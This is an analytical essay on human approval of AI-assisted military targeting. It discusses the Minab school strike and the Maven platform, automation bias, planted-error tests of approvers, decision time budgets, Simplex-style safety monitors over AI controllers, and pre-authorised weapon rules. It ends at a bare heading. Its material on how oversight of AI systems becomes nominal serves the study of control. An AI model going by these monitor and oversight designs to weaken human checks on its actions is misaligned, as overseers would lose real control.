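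By this arithmetic, proper review was feasible, since thirty people is not many for a command running a major air campaign. But the 20-person targeting team that the US Army demonstrated with Maven would be too small. With about seven people on duty at a time, it could give half an hour each to 336 targets a day if it did nothing else, and the campaign averaged 500 a day. A military that uses AI to cut its staff may therefore be creating the shortage of time that critics treat as unavoidable in war.

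### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon's investigator submitted findings in April to Central Command, the headquarters running the war, but the Pentagon had not published them by late October. Most of what the public knows comes from unnamed officials.

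Their accounts agree that the main cause was old data. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but by 2016 a fence separated the two. In satellite images, The New York Times (2026) found three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. However, when the Defense Intelligence Agency's coding reached Central Command, it still labelled the building a military target.

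US analysts spotted the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV's summary of American reporting. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* also describes a missed note and systems that didn't exchange data, and attributes these findings to the Los Angeles Times.

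Sources told CNN that the platform staff use to develop targets also contained repeated, more general alerts to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Senior commanders bypassed these alerts for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war.

AI's role is less certain. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. According to the CCTV summary, investigators listed over-reliance on AI among the causes because some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. If staff did expect Maven to flag such problems, they made an error of omission by taking the lack of a warning as confirmation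 that somebody had checked the intelligence.

Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people for the strike. Semafor added that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite pictures with old ones. RUSI agreed that the error was human, but judged that AI tools had almost certainly helped with tracking, modelling or matching weapons to the target. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the software didn't necessarily create the bad intelligence, but moved it into operational decisions faster and left fewer chances to verify it.

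These explanations are compatible, and together they count against the fatalistic form of the critics' argument. The reviewers probably did see only what their systems showed them, but if CNN's sources are right, one of those systems showed a warning that the intelligence was old, which was a reason to refuse or at least wait. The shortage of time was also partly a choice, since the school was a fixed building that the military had had years to recheck. A barrier that blocked any target with an expired verification might have saved the school without relying on unusually perceptive approvers.

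### What approval changes besides the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Minab shows how this could happen. Some staff trusted Maven to find stale data, Palantir treated the data as outside its responsibility, and any reviewer who relied on the agency's label would have assumed the agency had checked it. Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but we would still know very little about whether that person had any chance of making the correct one.

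Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 raised a similar concern. They warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, which held the hearing, is a House body that can't pass bills. Its hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Their warning was expert opinion, not the result of an investigation, and two of the five came from organisations that campaign on human rights.

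Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment later told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. Reviewing individual targets more carefully wouldn't fix this. An officer could correctly find that each of 1,000 targets was lawful and accurately located, yet have no authority to ask whether striking them all would achieve anything.

The barrier still makes a difference, despite critics' claims that it changes nothing. Even an approver who catches no bad targets prevents the software from firing by itself, and having to approve each order individually limits how quickly a fault can spread. A poor approver with a c of 0.3 would also spare 30 of the 100 farm trucks. The experiments suggest that c depends heavily on skill, effort and the order in which people see things, all of which a headquarters can change.

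### Looking before the advice arrives

The approver, like the second analyst discussed earlier, could be required to record a judgement before seeing the software's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and similar designs on 199 people making decisions about meals with a simulated AI. People using these designs followed wrong advice less often than people who simply saw the advice with an explanation, though they still followed it sometimes. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a unit that has to work this way will probably ask for the requirement to be removed.

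Answering before seeing the model's answer won't help an approver who lacks the skill to judge. Horowitz and Kahn's participants all answered first, and they still changed their answers in many of the disagreements. The method looks more promising with trained analysts, but it saves them no time, so a headquarters might use it for one target in ten, chosen at random. It could also use the recorded first judgements to measure how often skilled people disagree with the model when they haven't seen its answer.

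Showing raw evidence beside the recommendation takes less work, but it has to be the right evidence. At Minab, a recent picture next to the label would have shown a painted playground, while an old one would have made the approver more confident but no better informed. The screen should therefore show the date of each item and when a person last verified what the building was for.

Displaying the date of a target's last verification may not be enough, because commanders reportedly bypassed the alerts they had. A simple program can measure the age of a verification, so the barrier itself could reject any fixed target that nobody has rechecked within, say, ninety days. Commanders would object that this could block hundreds of valid targets on the first day of a war. They could still waive the rule for a named target with a senior officer's signature, but not for the whole list at once. The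 more likely danger is that staff would renew the dates without looking at new pictures, so somebody would have to audit the renewals.

### A reviewer with other sources

A second reviewer adds little when both people depend on the same data, as the earlier calculation of common-cause failures showed. Ten more officers looking at the agency's label probably wouldn't have found the school at Minab, because the useful information was in a separate system. A reviewer with access to that system, or just to commercial satellite pictures, could have found the school.

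Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This is reasonable, because comparing thousands of old and new pictures is tedious work that software can do well. But the gain depends on whether the checking program uses different pictures and databases from the program that proposed the target, and on how staff interpret "no discrepancy found". If they treat it as "verified", they will repeat the mistake that some of them reportedly made with Maven.

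A reviewer can also be independent by answering a different question. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) explains that in British targeting, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike a target, while a policy adviser considers whether it should. A legal strike may still divide a coalition or lose the cooperation of local people, so the policy adviser may have grounds for refusing even when the software has identified the target correctly. But this adviser, like the commander, will be guessing if the file doesn't mention a school next to the target.

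Requiring approvers to write down their reasons should make them more careful, and there is some evidence that accountability has this effect. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that people in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. The finding may not apply to a unit whose superiors count targets per day, because that unit is accountable for quantity.

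An approver can select "target confirmed" from a drop-down menu without thinking, and a language model can write a persuasive paragraph in seconds, so neither record shows that the approver considered the decision. A better rule would require the approver to name one piece of evidence that didn't come through the recommending system, such as a patrol's report or a new photograph. Investigators could then check whether the evidence existed. An approver who couldn't find any would learn that the available case for the target depended entirely on that system.

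### Planted errors and refusal rates

Airports test their security staff by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags. A targeting staff could similarly plant wrong recommendations among real ones to directly measure c, the share of wrong recommendations an approver refuses. If an approver refuses 18 of 20 planted errors, c is probably near 0.9.

Planted errors may also keep people alert. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Better software could therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch, because approvers would rarely see one. Planting errors makes them more frequent again, but it also adds work and probably leads approvers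 to refuse some good targets.

Staff who catch all of sixty planted errors could still have a true miss rate of about 5 percent. The test also covers only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. If every planted error is a truck labelled as a launcher, the test won't show whether staff can recognise that a former barracks has become a school. A planted target must never reach a real weapon, so its order should carry a number that the weapon's verification computer always rejects.

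How often approvers refuse the software's recommendations does not show, on its own, whether their approval is a real decision. The figure is easy to collect, and many people would look at it first.

| Approver | Wrong recommendations | Refusals | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks carefully | 20 | 20 (18 wrong, 2 sound) | 2 |
| Refuses every fiftieth without looking | 20 | 20 (mostly sound) | About 20 |
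| Checks carefully | 1 | About 3 | About 0.1 |
| Approves nearly everything without looking | 20 | 3 (mostly sound) | About 20 |

The first two approvers both refuse 2 percent, but one catches nearly all the errors and the other almost none. The last two both refuse 0.3 percent, but one has excellent software and checks it properly, while the other doesn't check at all. A low rate might also mean that analysts removed the bad targets earlier, and a high rate might mean that the unit was short of bombs.

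To interpret the figure, a supervisor has to know how often the software is wrong. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. The software has changed since then, and an object it misidentifies doesn't always become a recommended target. But if 40 percent of its recommendations were wrong and an approver refused only 2 percent, at least 38 percent of all recommendations would be both wrong and approved.

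Refusal rates are more useful for noticing a change. If an officer's rate falls from 4 percent to 0.5 percent in a busy week, with the same software and the same kinds of target, the officer has probably stopped checking the recommendations. A supervisor could test this by sending the officer a few recommendations with planted errors.

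## Decisions too fast for human approval

Independent reviewers and fresh photographs take time, and some actions can't wait for them. The time available ranges from hours for a planned strike, through the minutes a president would have after a missile warning, to milliseconds on a power grid. A person can approve an action only if everything fits this time budget:

detection + analysis + human decision + transmission + action ≤ time available

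### Three time budgets

A missile that skims the sea stays below a ship's radar horizon until it is close. RF Essentials' *Radar Horizon Calculation for Low-Altitude Detection* puts that horizon at 31.8 km for an antenna 30 metres above the water and a missile flying at 5 metres. The slower anti-ship missiles fly at Mach 0.9, or about 300 metres per second, according to *SHIP SELF-DEFENSE SYSTEM (SSDS)*, a text for US Navy fire controlmen. Such a missile would reach the ship from 30 km away in about 100 seconds.

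The crew can't spend all of that time deciding, because an interceptor has to fly out to meet the missile. Boord and Hoffman, in *Missile Defense Problem*, use a reaction time of ten seconds in one example. Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey (2001), in *Integrated Ship Defense*, put a typical manual decision at 15 seconds. Together these delays total 25 seconds. If an interceptor launches then and averages 700 metres per second, it will meet the missile about 16 km from the ship, after 47.5 seconds in all.

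There is therefore time for a human decision, but interceptors sometimes miss, and the ship needs the remaining time for more attempts. Prengaman and colleagues calculate that a ship typically needs to be able to engage each missile three times. Suppose each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of success, each new attempt takes ten seconds to prepare, and the ship can't intercept anything closer than 1 km.

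| Human approval | Attempts before impact | Chance that the missile gets through |
|---|---|---|
| None, in automatic mode | 4 | 0.16% |
| Once for each missile | 3 | 0.8% |
| Before every attempt | 2 | 4% |

Approving each target once adds much less risk than approving every shot, but a hit by an incoming missile is still five times as likely as in automatic mode. If four missiles arrive together and one officer considers them in turn, the last decision comes after 70 seconds, when the fourth missile is 9 km away. Against a supersonic missile, even one approval takes too long. In an example from Prengaman and colleagues, the missile crosses the horizon 10 nautical miles away and arrives in 20 seconds, so a 15-second decision would leave five seconds for the rest of the response.

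A short circuit on a power line leaves even less time to respond. At 60 hertz, one cycle of alternating current lasts 16.7 milliseconds. Suppose grid engineers want the fault cleared within five cycles, or 83 milliseconds, before it damages equipment or throws nearby generators out of step. A fast relay needs about one cycle to recognise the fault, and the breaker needs perhaps three more to interrupt the current. A person needs around 200 milliseconds just to press a button after seeing a light, even without making a judgement.

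For the rocket launcher beside the farm building, suppose that the commander has four hours. The strike figures below are invented.

| Stage | Missile, one attempt | Short circuit | Planned strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and analysis | 10 s | 17 ms | 120 min |
| Human decision | 15 s | At least 200 ms | 30 min |
| Transmission | Under 0.1 s | Under 1 ms | 1 min |
| Action | 22.5 s | 50 ms | 60 min |
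| Total | About 47.5 s | At least 267 ms | 211 min |
| Time available | 100 s | 83 ms | 240 min |

Most of the delay in the strike comes from analysis and the aircraft's flight. The human decision takes only a seventh of the total time, so removing it would save little. The short circuit is the only case in the table that leaves no time for a human decision. Even there, whether a person can approve the action depends on the speed of the event, not the type of equipment. The same breaker may also have to open for a slow overload, such as the earlier example of the line at 112 percent of its rating, and the operator then has minutes to decide.

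### Deciding before the missile appears

In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship fired none of its defensive weapons. *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (Whitely, 2001) cites the attack as evidence that ships need an instant response even in peacetime. The Ship Self-Defense System, which the US Navy developed for aircraft carriers and amphibious ships, can respond instantly because officers authorise its actions in advance. They enter engagement rules, then monitor the system while it applies them.

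The Navy calls a set of these rules a doctrine statement. In an example from Prengaman and colleagues, the system may fire at an unidentified airborne object if a radar is tracking it at 500 knots or more and it has failed one check of a coded military identification signal. The statement authorises two missiles. Officers assign the statement to a sector around the ship and can add limits on altitude and on how close the object's path will come. They also control when the statement applies by switching it on and off.

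Such a rule can prevent a launch that a frightened crew would approve. In July 1988, a person aboard the cruiser USS *Vincennes* approved the launch that shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis combat system recorded it climbing at about 380 knots. A 500-knot minimum would have prevented an automatic launch. But an airliner with a strong tailwind can exceed 500 knots, and no airliner can answer a coded military signal, so an officer who left the altitude limit blank would be taking a serious risk.

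Pre-authorisation also requires a decision about how often the system may be wrong. Prengaman and colleagues report rates that specialists in ship defence generally accept. The system may falsely recommend an engagement once in *x* hours, where *x* is classified. It may fire the close-in gun by mistake only once in 10*x* hours, and a missile only once in 100*x* hours. To apply these limits, the software scores each radar track by the logarithm of the average number of hours between false tracks of that quality:

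score = log₁₀(hours between false tracks)

A track scores 1.38 if tracks of its quality prove false once every 24 hours. An automatic missile launch normally requires a score two points higher than a recommendation to an operator, because a two-point increase means a hundred times fewer false tracks. Engineers can measure these rates at a test site every day without firing anything. In a quick-reaction mode, however, the system may fire on evidence that would otherwise support only a recommendation.

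The score mainly measures whether a track is real, so a real airliner can score high. Prengaman and colleagues treat firing on friendly forces as a separate and very serious problem that requires automatic identification. A headquarters that adopted their method for a targeting model would need to measure how often the model mistakes civilians for combatants, which is much harder than counting false radar tracks.

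### A veto that runs alongside

The main attraction of a human on the loop is that an officer can consider a veto while the system carries out the other stages, whereas waiting for approval adds to the response time. The officer can study the target while the system aims, and even after launch if the crew can destroy the interceptor in flight.

Finding a reason to object takes as long as finding a reason to approve. If a person needs 15 seconds to assess a supersonic missile and the system fires after five, a veto comes too late to prevent the launch. For this reason, Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, doubts that human oversight of automatic defences is as meaningful as its supporters believe. People often compare human-machine teams to a centaur, with a human head directing an animal's body. Deveraux discusses the view of the philosophers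 Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke that these teams are more like a minotaur, with an animal's head on a human body.

A veto is better at preventing a second mistake than the first. An officer who sees a missile leave for no good reason can switch the system off before it fires again. Limiting the number of missiles makes this safer, because a system authorised to fire two has to stop after the second until it receives a new authorisation, even if the officer is unconscious or looking at the wrong screen.

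Operators also have to know what the controls will do. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) describes how American units put Patriot launchers on standby after the first accident of 2003 so that firing would require a deliberate human step. An officer later ordered launchers back to ready, intending only to prepare, but the system fired automatically and caused the second accident. If a system already has a pre-authorised target, turning it on has the same effect as ordering it to fire, and the switch's label should make that clear.

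### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Some equipment can have an automatic safeguard that acts faster than a person could veto a command. In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s, a complex controller runs a process while a small monitor tracks its state. The monitor switches control to a simple, thoroughly verified controller before the process reaches a state from which the simple controller couldn't recover. Nobody has to verify the complex controller, so it can be a neural network.

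Suppose that an AI system fills a waterworks tank which overflows at 10 metres. The water can't rise faster than 2 centimetres a second, the inlet valve takes 30 seconds to close, and the monitor checks the level every five seconds. In the worst case, the water rises after the last safe reading by

0.02 × (30 + 5) = 0.7 metres

The monitor therefore closes the valve whenever the level reaches 9.3 metres. Below that, the AI may operate the valve without restriction. Simplex bases its switching point on how long recovery takes, unlike a safety system that trips at a fixed danger limit. After the switch, the simple controller can keep the waterworks running instead of shutting it down.

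The calculation is the same however clever or faulty the AI is, but it changes if the other numbers do. For example, if the AI can start a second pump, the water may rise at 4 centimetres a second, which would make the tank overflow. Like a safety instrumented system, the monitor also needs its own sensor, and its commands to the valve must override the AI's.

Simplex, like a policy engine, needs an unsafe condition that an instrument can measure. It also needs a safe state to fall back on. Strikes often lack both. Holding fire is a safe fallback for a planned strike, but not for a ship with an incoming missile 9 km away. A monitor could still enforce the measurable parts of a pre-authorisation, such as an area boundary, a time limit or the number of weapons released, whatever the targeting model recommends.

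### Fixed rules and trained models

There is a reason to let a relay open a breaker with nobody watching but refuse a trained model the same freedom, even when the model is more accurate on average. The person who grants that freedom can know more beforehand about how the relay will behave.

A common type of relay divides the voltage on a line by the current. In normal use, a line might carry 500 amperes at 133,000 volts, a ratio of 266 ohms. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the ratio falls to roughly the resistance of the wire between the relay and the fault (strictly, its impedance, the equivalent for alternating current). If the whole line measures 40 ohms, engineers might set the relay to trip below 32. A fault halfway along gives 20 ohms, so the relay opens the breaker. A person approves the setting in advance, and the conditions it covers fit on one page.

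Fixed rules can still fail badly. On 14 August 2003, a relay in Ohio disconnected the Sammis–Star transmission line, which had no short circuit. Heavy load and low voltage had pushed the ratio of voltage to current into the range that the relay treated as a distant fault. The loss of the line set off a cascade that left about 50 million people without power. But engineers could work out exactly why the relay had tripped, and regulators then required grid companies to set such relays so that heavy load alone would not trip them.

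ARI draws a similar contrast between older air defences and newer AI. It quotes a description of the software in Aegis and Patriot as "straightforward, deterministic IF-THEN codes", whose behaviour engineers can in principle specify completely. A trained model's rules come from its training examples, and the model may fail without warning when conditions change. The Pentagon's Maven software, trained on images from the Middle East, was of little use in Ukraine until its developers added local satellite pictures. ARI also cites a case in which researchers put tape on a stop sign and an image-recognition system identified it as a speed limit sign.

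A neural network that nobody is retraining can give the same answer to the same input every time, so ARI overstates one part of this contrast when it says that neural networks are not deterministic. ARI itself warns that enemies can exploit such reproducible behaviour. But nobody can list in advance the inputs that will make the network fire. A commander who pre-authorises it is therefore approving actions that neither the commander nor the developer can describe, so the approval does little to limit what the network may do. Enemies can also exploit a fixed rule, for example by flying at 490 knots, but the officer who wrote the rule will at least know about that gap.

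One way to use AI here is to limit it to the steps that people have time to review. Before a storm, a model could propose new relay settings for the lines most likely to fail. An engineer would have an hour to check them, and the relays would then apply them in milliseconds without input from the model. A ship's software could likewise draft a doctrine statement for an officer to edit before the ship enters a dangerous strait.

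### Encoding intent in advance

In *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, 2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University propose building the commander's intent into military software from the start, rather than relying on a person to approve the final strike. They argue that by then the software has already positioned forces and ranked targets, leaving the person only a few options. Requiring approval at every earlier step, they say, would sacrifice the speed that makes AI attractive.

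Their model, SYNTHComm, describes the software's behaviour as a spectrum, like the low and high notes in a piece of music. Low frequencies stand for things that change slowly, such as policy and the purpose of the operation, and high frequencies for quick reactions to local events. A weighting function W strengthens or weakens each part of the autonomous behaviour A to give the behaviour that results, S. Put simply:

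S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

Annett and Giordano are right about the shrinking options, since commanders can approve only the candidates they see. But how quickly information changes is a poor guide to whether it is correct. At Minab, a school had been labeled a military building for years, so a filter that preserved slow-changing information would have preserved the mistake. A child walking into the target area is a rapid local change, and the formula doesn't specify whether W should strengthen or weaken the software's response. The article gives no example weights or test results.

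SYNTHComm also gives the system that generates the recommendations the authority to act on them. Control would come from continuously shaping the software's behaviour "rather than through discrete commands", so there would be no separate authorisation for anyone to withhold. A commander's intent could still guide the software's proposals, as long as a separate device checked each action against fixed limits.

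Deveraux makes a more practical case for deciding in advance, arguing that people exercise judgement before they activate a weapon because they design it, choose its mission and decide where and when to use it. Deveraux proposes training and certifying the planners, giving named commanders the authority to release the weapon, restricting its use, and investigating accidents. A planning checklist would include flight paths, areas, permitted targets and how long the weapon may operate without human contact.

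One of Deveraux's precedents, the American Mark 60 CAPTOR mine, shows how well this can work. During the Cold War it lay on the seabed, listened for submarines and launched a torpedo at them without further approval. It ignored surface ships, so in a narrow stretch of ocean that Soviet submarines had to cross, very little other than a Soviet submarine could trigger it.

Deveraux's hypothetical missions are riskier. One would let weapons search for tents with heavy radio emissions, as a sign of an enemy command post, but a field hospital also has tents and radios. Another would attack groups of three or more vehicles on a supply route, which could describe an aid convoy. A rough formula shows how the limits affect the danger:

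expected wrong attacks = civilian vehicles per hour × hours × chance of mistaking each one

If 20 civilian vehicles an hour use a road and the weapon mistakes one in a hundred for a target, a 12-hour mission will result in an average of 2.4 wrong attacks. A two-hour mission will result in an average of 0.4. On a military track used by one civilian vehicle an hour, the average is 0.12 over the full 12 hours. Loading only two munitions limits wrong attacks to two, even if the true error rate is far higher than one in a hundred. If an aid convoy exactly matches the target description, the weapon will almost certainly mistake it for a target.

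Deveraux wants to redefine the loop as everything people do in designing and using a weapon, so that no weapon could count as outside human control. That would make the word useless, because a mine for submarines and a drone told to attack anything suspicious would both count as under human control. Pre-authorisation keeps advice separate from authority only when the approver can foresee what the weapon will attack and a device other than the targeting model enforces the limits.

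### Whether five seconds allows judgement

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. The rule wouldn't apply to time-critical defences, such as systems that shoot down rockets or protect tanks from incoming grenades.

ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* derives the number largely from research on drivers taking back control of automated cars. According to ARI, people with less than about three seconds can't form even a minimal picture of the situation, and the benefit of more time levels off after about seven. The driving study in ARI's notes, by Zhenji Lu and colleagues, showed 34 people short clips of traffic and asked them to reconstruct the scene, which is a different task from deciding whether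 a target is legitimate. Participants stopped getting better at placing the cars at around seven to twelve seconds, but their estimates of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds, the length of the longest clip.

Other evidence suggests that five seconds is too short. It is a third of the manual decision time that Prengaman and colleagues consider typical, and the crews in their paper face a much simpler question than whether a building is still a barracks. ARI's minimum would also have allowed the twenty-second checks reportedly given to Lavender's recommendations in Gaza. At five seconds each, one person could legally approve 720 targets an hour.

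The same problem appears in ARI's own fictional example, in which a naval officer sees a model's recommendation to attack a boat, with 94 percent confidence. She has no time to ask whether the radio signal came from that boat, or whether the model had ever seen that type of hull from that angle, and five seconds wouldn't be enough to find out.

ARI acknowledges that besides time, operators need training, well-designed screens and commanders who expect them to question the software. It calls five seconds a minimum, which the services could raise for targets near civilians. Its better argument is that the rule would make human involvement the default, so anyone who wanted to remove it would have to justify the exception. But the rule would do this only if the law required an operator to actively approve firing. A law that only required a five-second wait would permit a weapon that fires automatically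 when the time runs out, like the grid's sixty-second timeout. If approval were required, the length of the wait would matter less.

The exceptions should also depend on the time available. Five seconds is a twentieth of the time available against the subsonic missile and a quarter of the time available against the supersonic one, though both attacks call for "time-critical" defence. Before using automatic mode, a commander could be required to show that there isn't enough time for human approval, instead of relying on the weapon's category.

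### The fear of a faster enemy

ARI concedes that if China or Russia fielded weapons that attack at machine speed, a five-second American delay would be a disadvantage. Commanders have good reason to worry about this in a duel, because if two armed drones detect each other at the same moment, the one that waits for human approval will probably lose.

Most of the time that AI can save in a planned strike comes from faster analysis rather than from removing the human decision. Suppose software cuts the analysis in the earlier example from 120 minutes to 12. The total falls from 211 minutes to 103 with the human decision intact. Removing that decision too would cut the total to 73, so the commander can get 78 percent of the possible saving while keeping the break point. But the decision now takes 29 percent of the total instead of 14 percent, and it will look like the bottleneck to anyone trying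 to save more time.

The US Navy's Aegis system already combines operator control with automatic modes. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025), a Navy article, reports that Aegis cuts the time from detection to firing to seconds, but still describes operators as selecting the weapon. The automatic modes are for attacks that leave operators no time to do so. A navy could keep these modes for incoming missiles without using them against launchers, buildings or people on shore, where the enemy's speed seldom leaves only seconds to decide.

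Losing the radio link is a different problem from speed, although people often discuss the two together. A drone out of contact may have hours to spare, but no approval can reach it. ARI calls this the strongest operational case for autonomy, but also the one in which nobody can step in when something goes wrong. For a fixed target, the drone's commander can sign the order before take-off, as described earlier. For a launcher that might be anywhere in the valley, the drone could photograph it and fly back into radio range to request approval, but sometimes the launcher will have gone by the time anyone answers.

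## What separation costs in integration

Before the US military adopted the Maven Smart System, its targeting staff worked across eight or nine computer systems and moved each detection from one to the next by hand. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, as saying that people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. These manual transfers separated analysis from execution, though hardly anyone had intended them as a safeguard.

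Connecting the system that gives advice to the system that acts on it means nobody has to retype data between them, so the work needs fewer people. Everyone looks at the same map, so nobody plans a strike around a target that another office removed yesterday. Analysts also get the results sooner, while there is still time to use them in the next recommendation. A designer who wants to keep the systems separate has to show that doing so doesn't sacrifice all these benefits.

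### From detection to strike on one screen

*Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) traces the platform to Cukor's idea of a digital map on which a soldier would click a white dot, get its coordinates and attack. Cukor had hoped that Google would build the map, but Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. By 2024, the version at Central Command used 179 data sources.

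Image-recognition models search live video from drones and satellites and draw a yellow box around each possible target. When a user selects a box, it becomes a detection and enters a sequence of tasks for the staff. An algorithm then ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could make the attack, and the user can compare their distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through the same feeds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, demonstrated the first part in March 2026 with the words "left click, right click, left click", as DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reported.

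People still have to check the software's labels, choose among its options and approve the attack. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, once somebody approves, Maven automatically sends the target data and the fire order to an artillery unit through AFATDS, the system that the Army and Marine Corps use to command their artillery. The Kentucky National Guard describes the same sequence in one of its brigades, where staff validate a detection against the commander's objective before the data goes into AFATDS to generate a fire mission.

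The approval therefore happens inside the platform that made the recommendation. This could still separate advice from authority to act if AFATDS rejected any order without proof of approval. If AFATDS accepts whatever Maven sends, the separation depends entirely on Maven's software and permissions. The published descriptions do not specify whether AFATDS requires such proof.

CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing rigour, because users can validate the AI's labels quickly. That is plausible, but CSIS gives no error rates to support it. A former senior defence official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) was more cautious, and thought it would be "a big deal" if Maven moved from sharing information to exercising command and control.

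### How the Army measured the savings

The earlier claim that the XVIII Airborne Corps did with 20 people what had taken more than 2,000 in 2003 comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024). The more than 2,000 people staffed the targeting cell for urgent strikes during the invasion of Iraq, while the figure of 20 comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, watched one exercise, and had access to training events and data from the Corps, a partner in the research.

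Probasco studied how the Army developed Maven, not how well it works, and gives no target count, error rate or test protocol. The sources also differ on the date. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco put the achievement in 2022, while CSIS links it to exercises in 2023 and 2024. Targeting is also easier in an exercise than in an invasion, because the targets are practice targets and nobody has moved into nearby buildings. Maven probably does save a great deal of labour, but "a hundred times fewer people" isn't a repeatable measurement.

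The figures for speed have a similar limit. In the first experiment, in 2020, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in a satellite image and the system passed the target to a Marine missile unit. That "digital target pass" took 743 minutes. By 2024 it took less than one minute, the Corps' deputy commander said in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. This time measures how fast data travels between units and doesn't depend on whether the algorithm identified the target correctly. In 2025 the director of the agency that then ran much of Maven gave a broader figure, saying that in one exercise a targeting cell's time from sensing a target to engaging it had fallen from hours to minutes (Breaking Defense, 2025).

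Army leaders hope that units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting targets they dismiss as well as those they attack. If a cell of 20 people did nothing else, each decision would get

20 × 3,600 / 1,000 = 72 seconds

of one person's time. That has to cover everyone who handles the target, so a proposal that two people check gets 36 seconds from each. Katrina Manson, whose book on Project Maven draws on more than 200 interviews, thinks the cost is already visible. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's figures that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards, and Manson's view that the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding.

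Some evidence points the other way. Probasco found that soldiers who noticed an algorithm getting less accurate switched it off, and in one case got the developers to improve its performance in changing weather. But those soldiers had worked beside the engineers for years, and most new users won't have.

### A permanent programme

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a *program of record* by the end of September, which gives it a separate line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan. Feinberg aimed to put AI-enabled decisions at the centre of a network linking sensors to weapons, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract rose from $480 million in 2024 to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. For 2027 the Pentagon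 requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system.

Permanent status could improve safety, since Feinberg promised rigorous testing and clear accountability, which experimental projects often lack. But he also told officials to adjust the timetable if any transition task would harm delivery to the troops, and another former official suspected that the rush had left security flaws.

Use of the platform kept growing in the meantime. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that it had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 by 22 September, but did not say whether the transition was on schedule. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reported that the Marine Corps began giving accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the covered commands on 1 October.

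*Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. An officer who doubts what Maven shows therefore has fewer other sources to check, though some of the older systems were probably just slow. NORAD officers exposed the false alarm of 1979 by checking other sources.

### Google stops asking its operators

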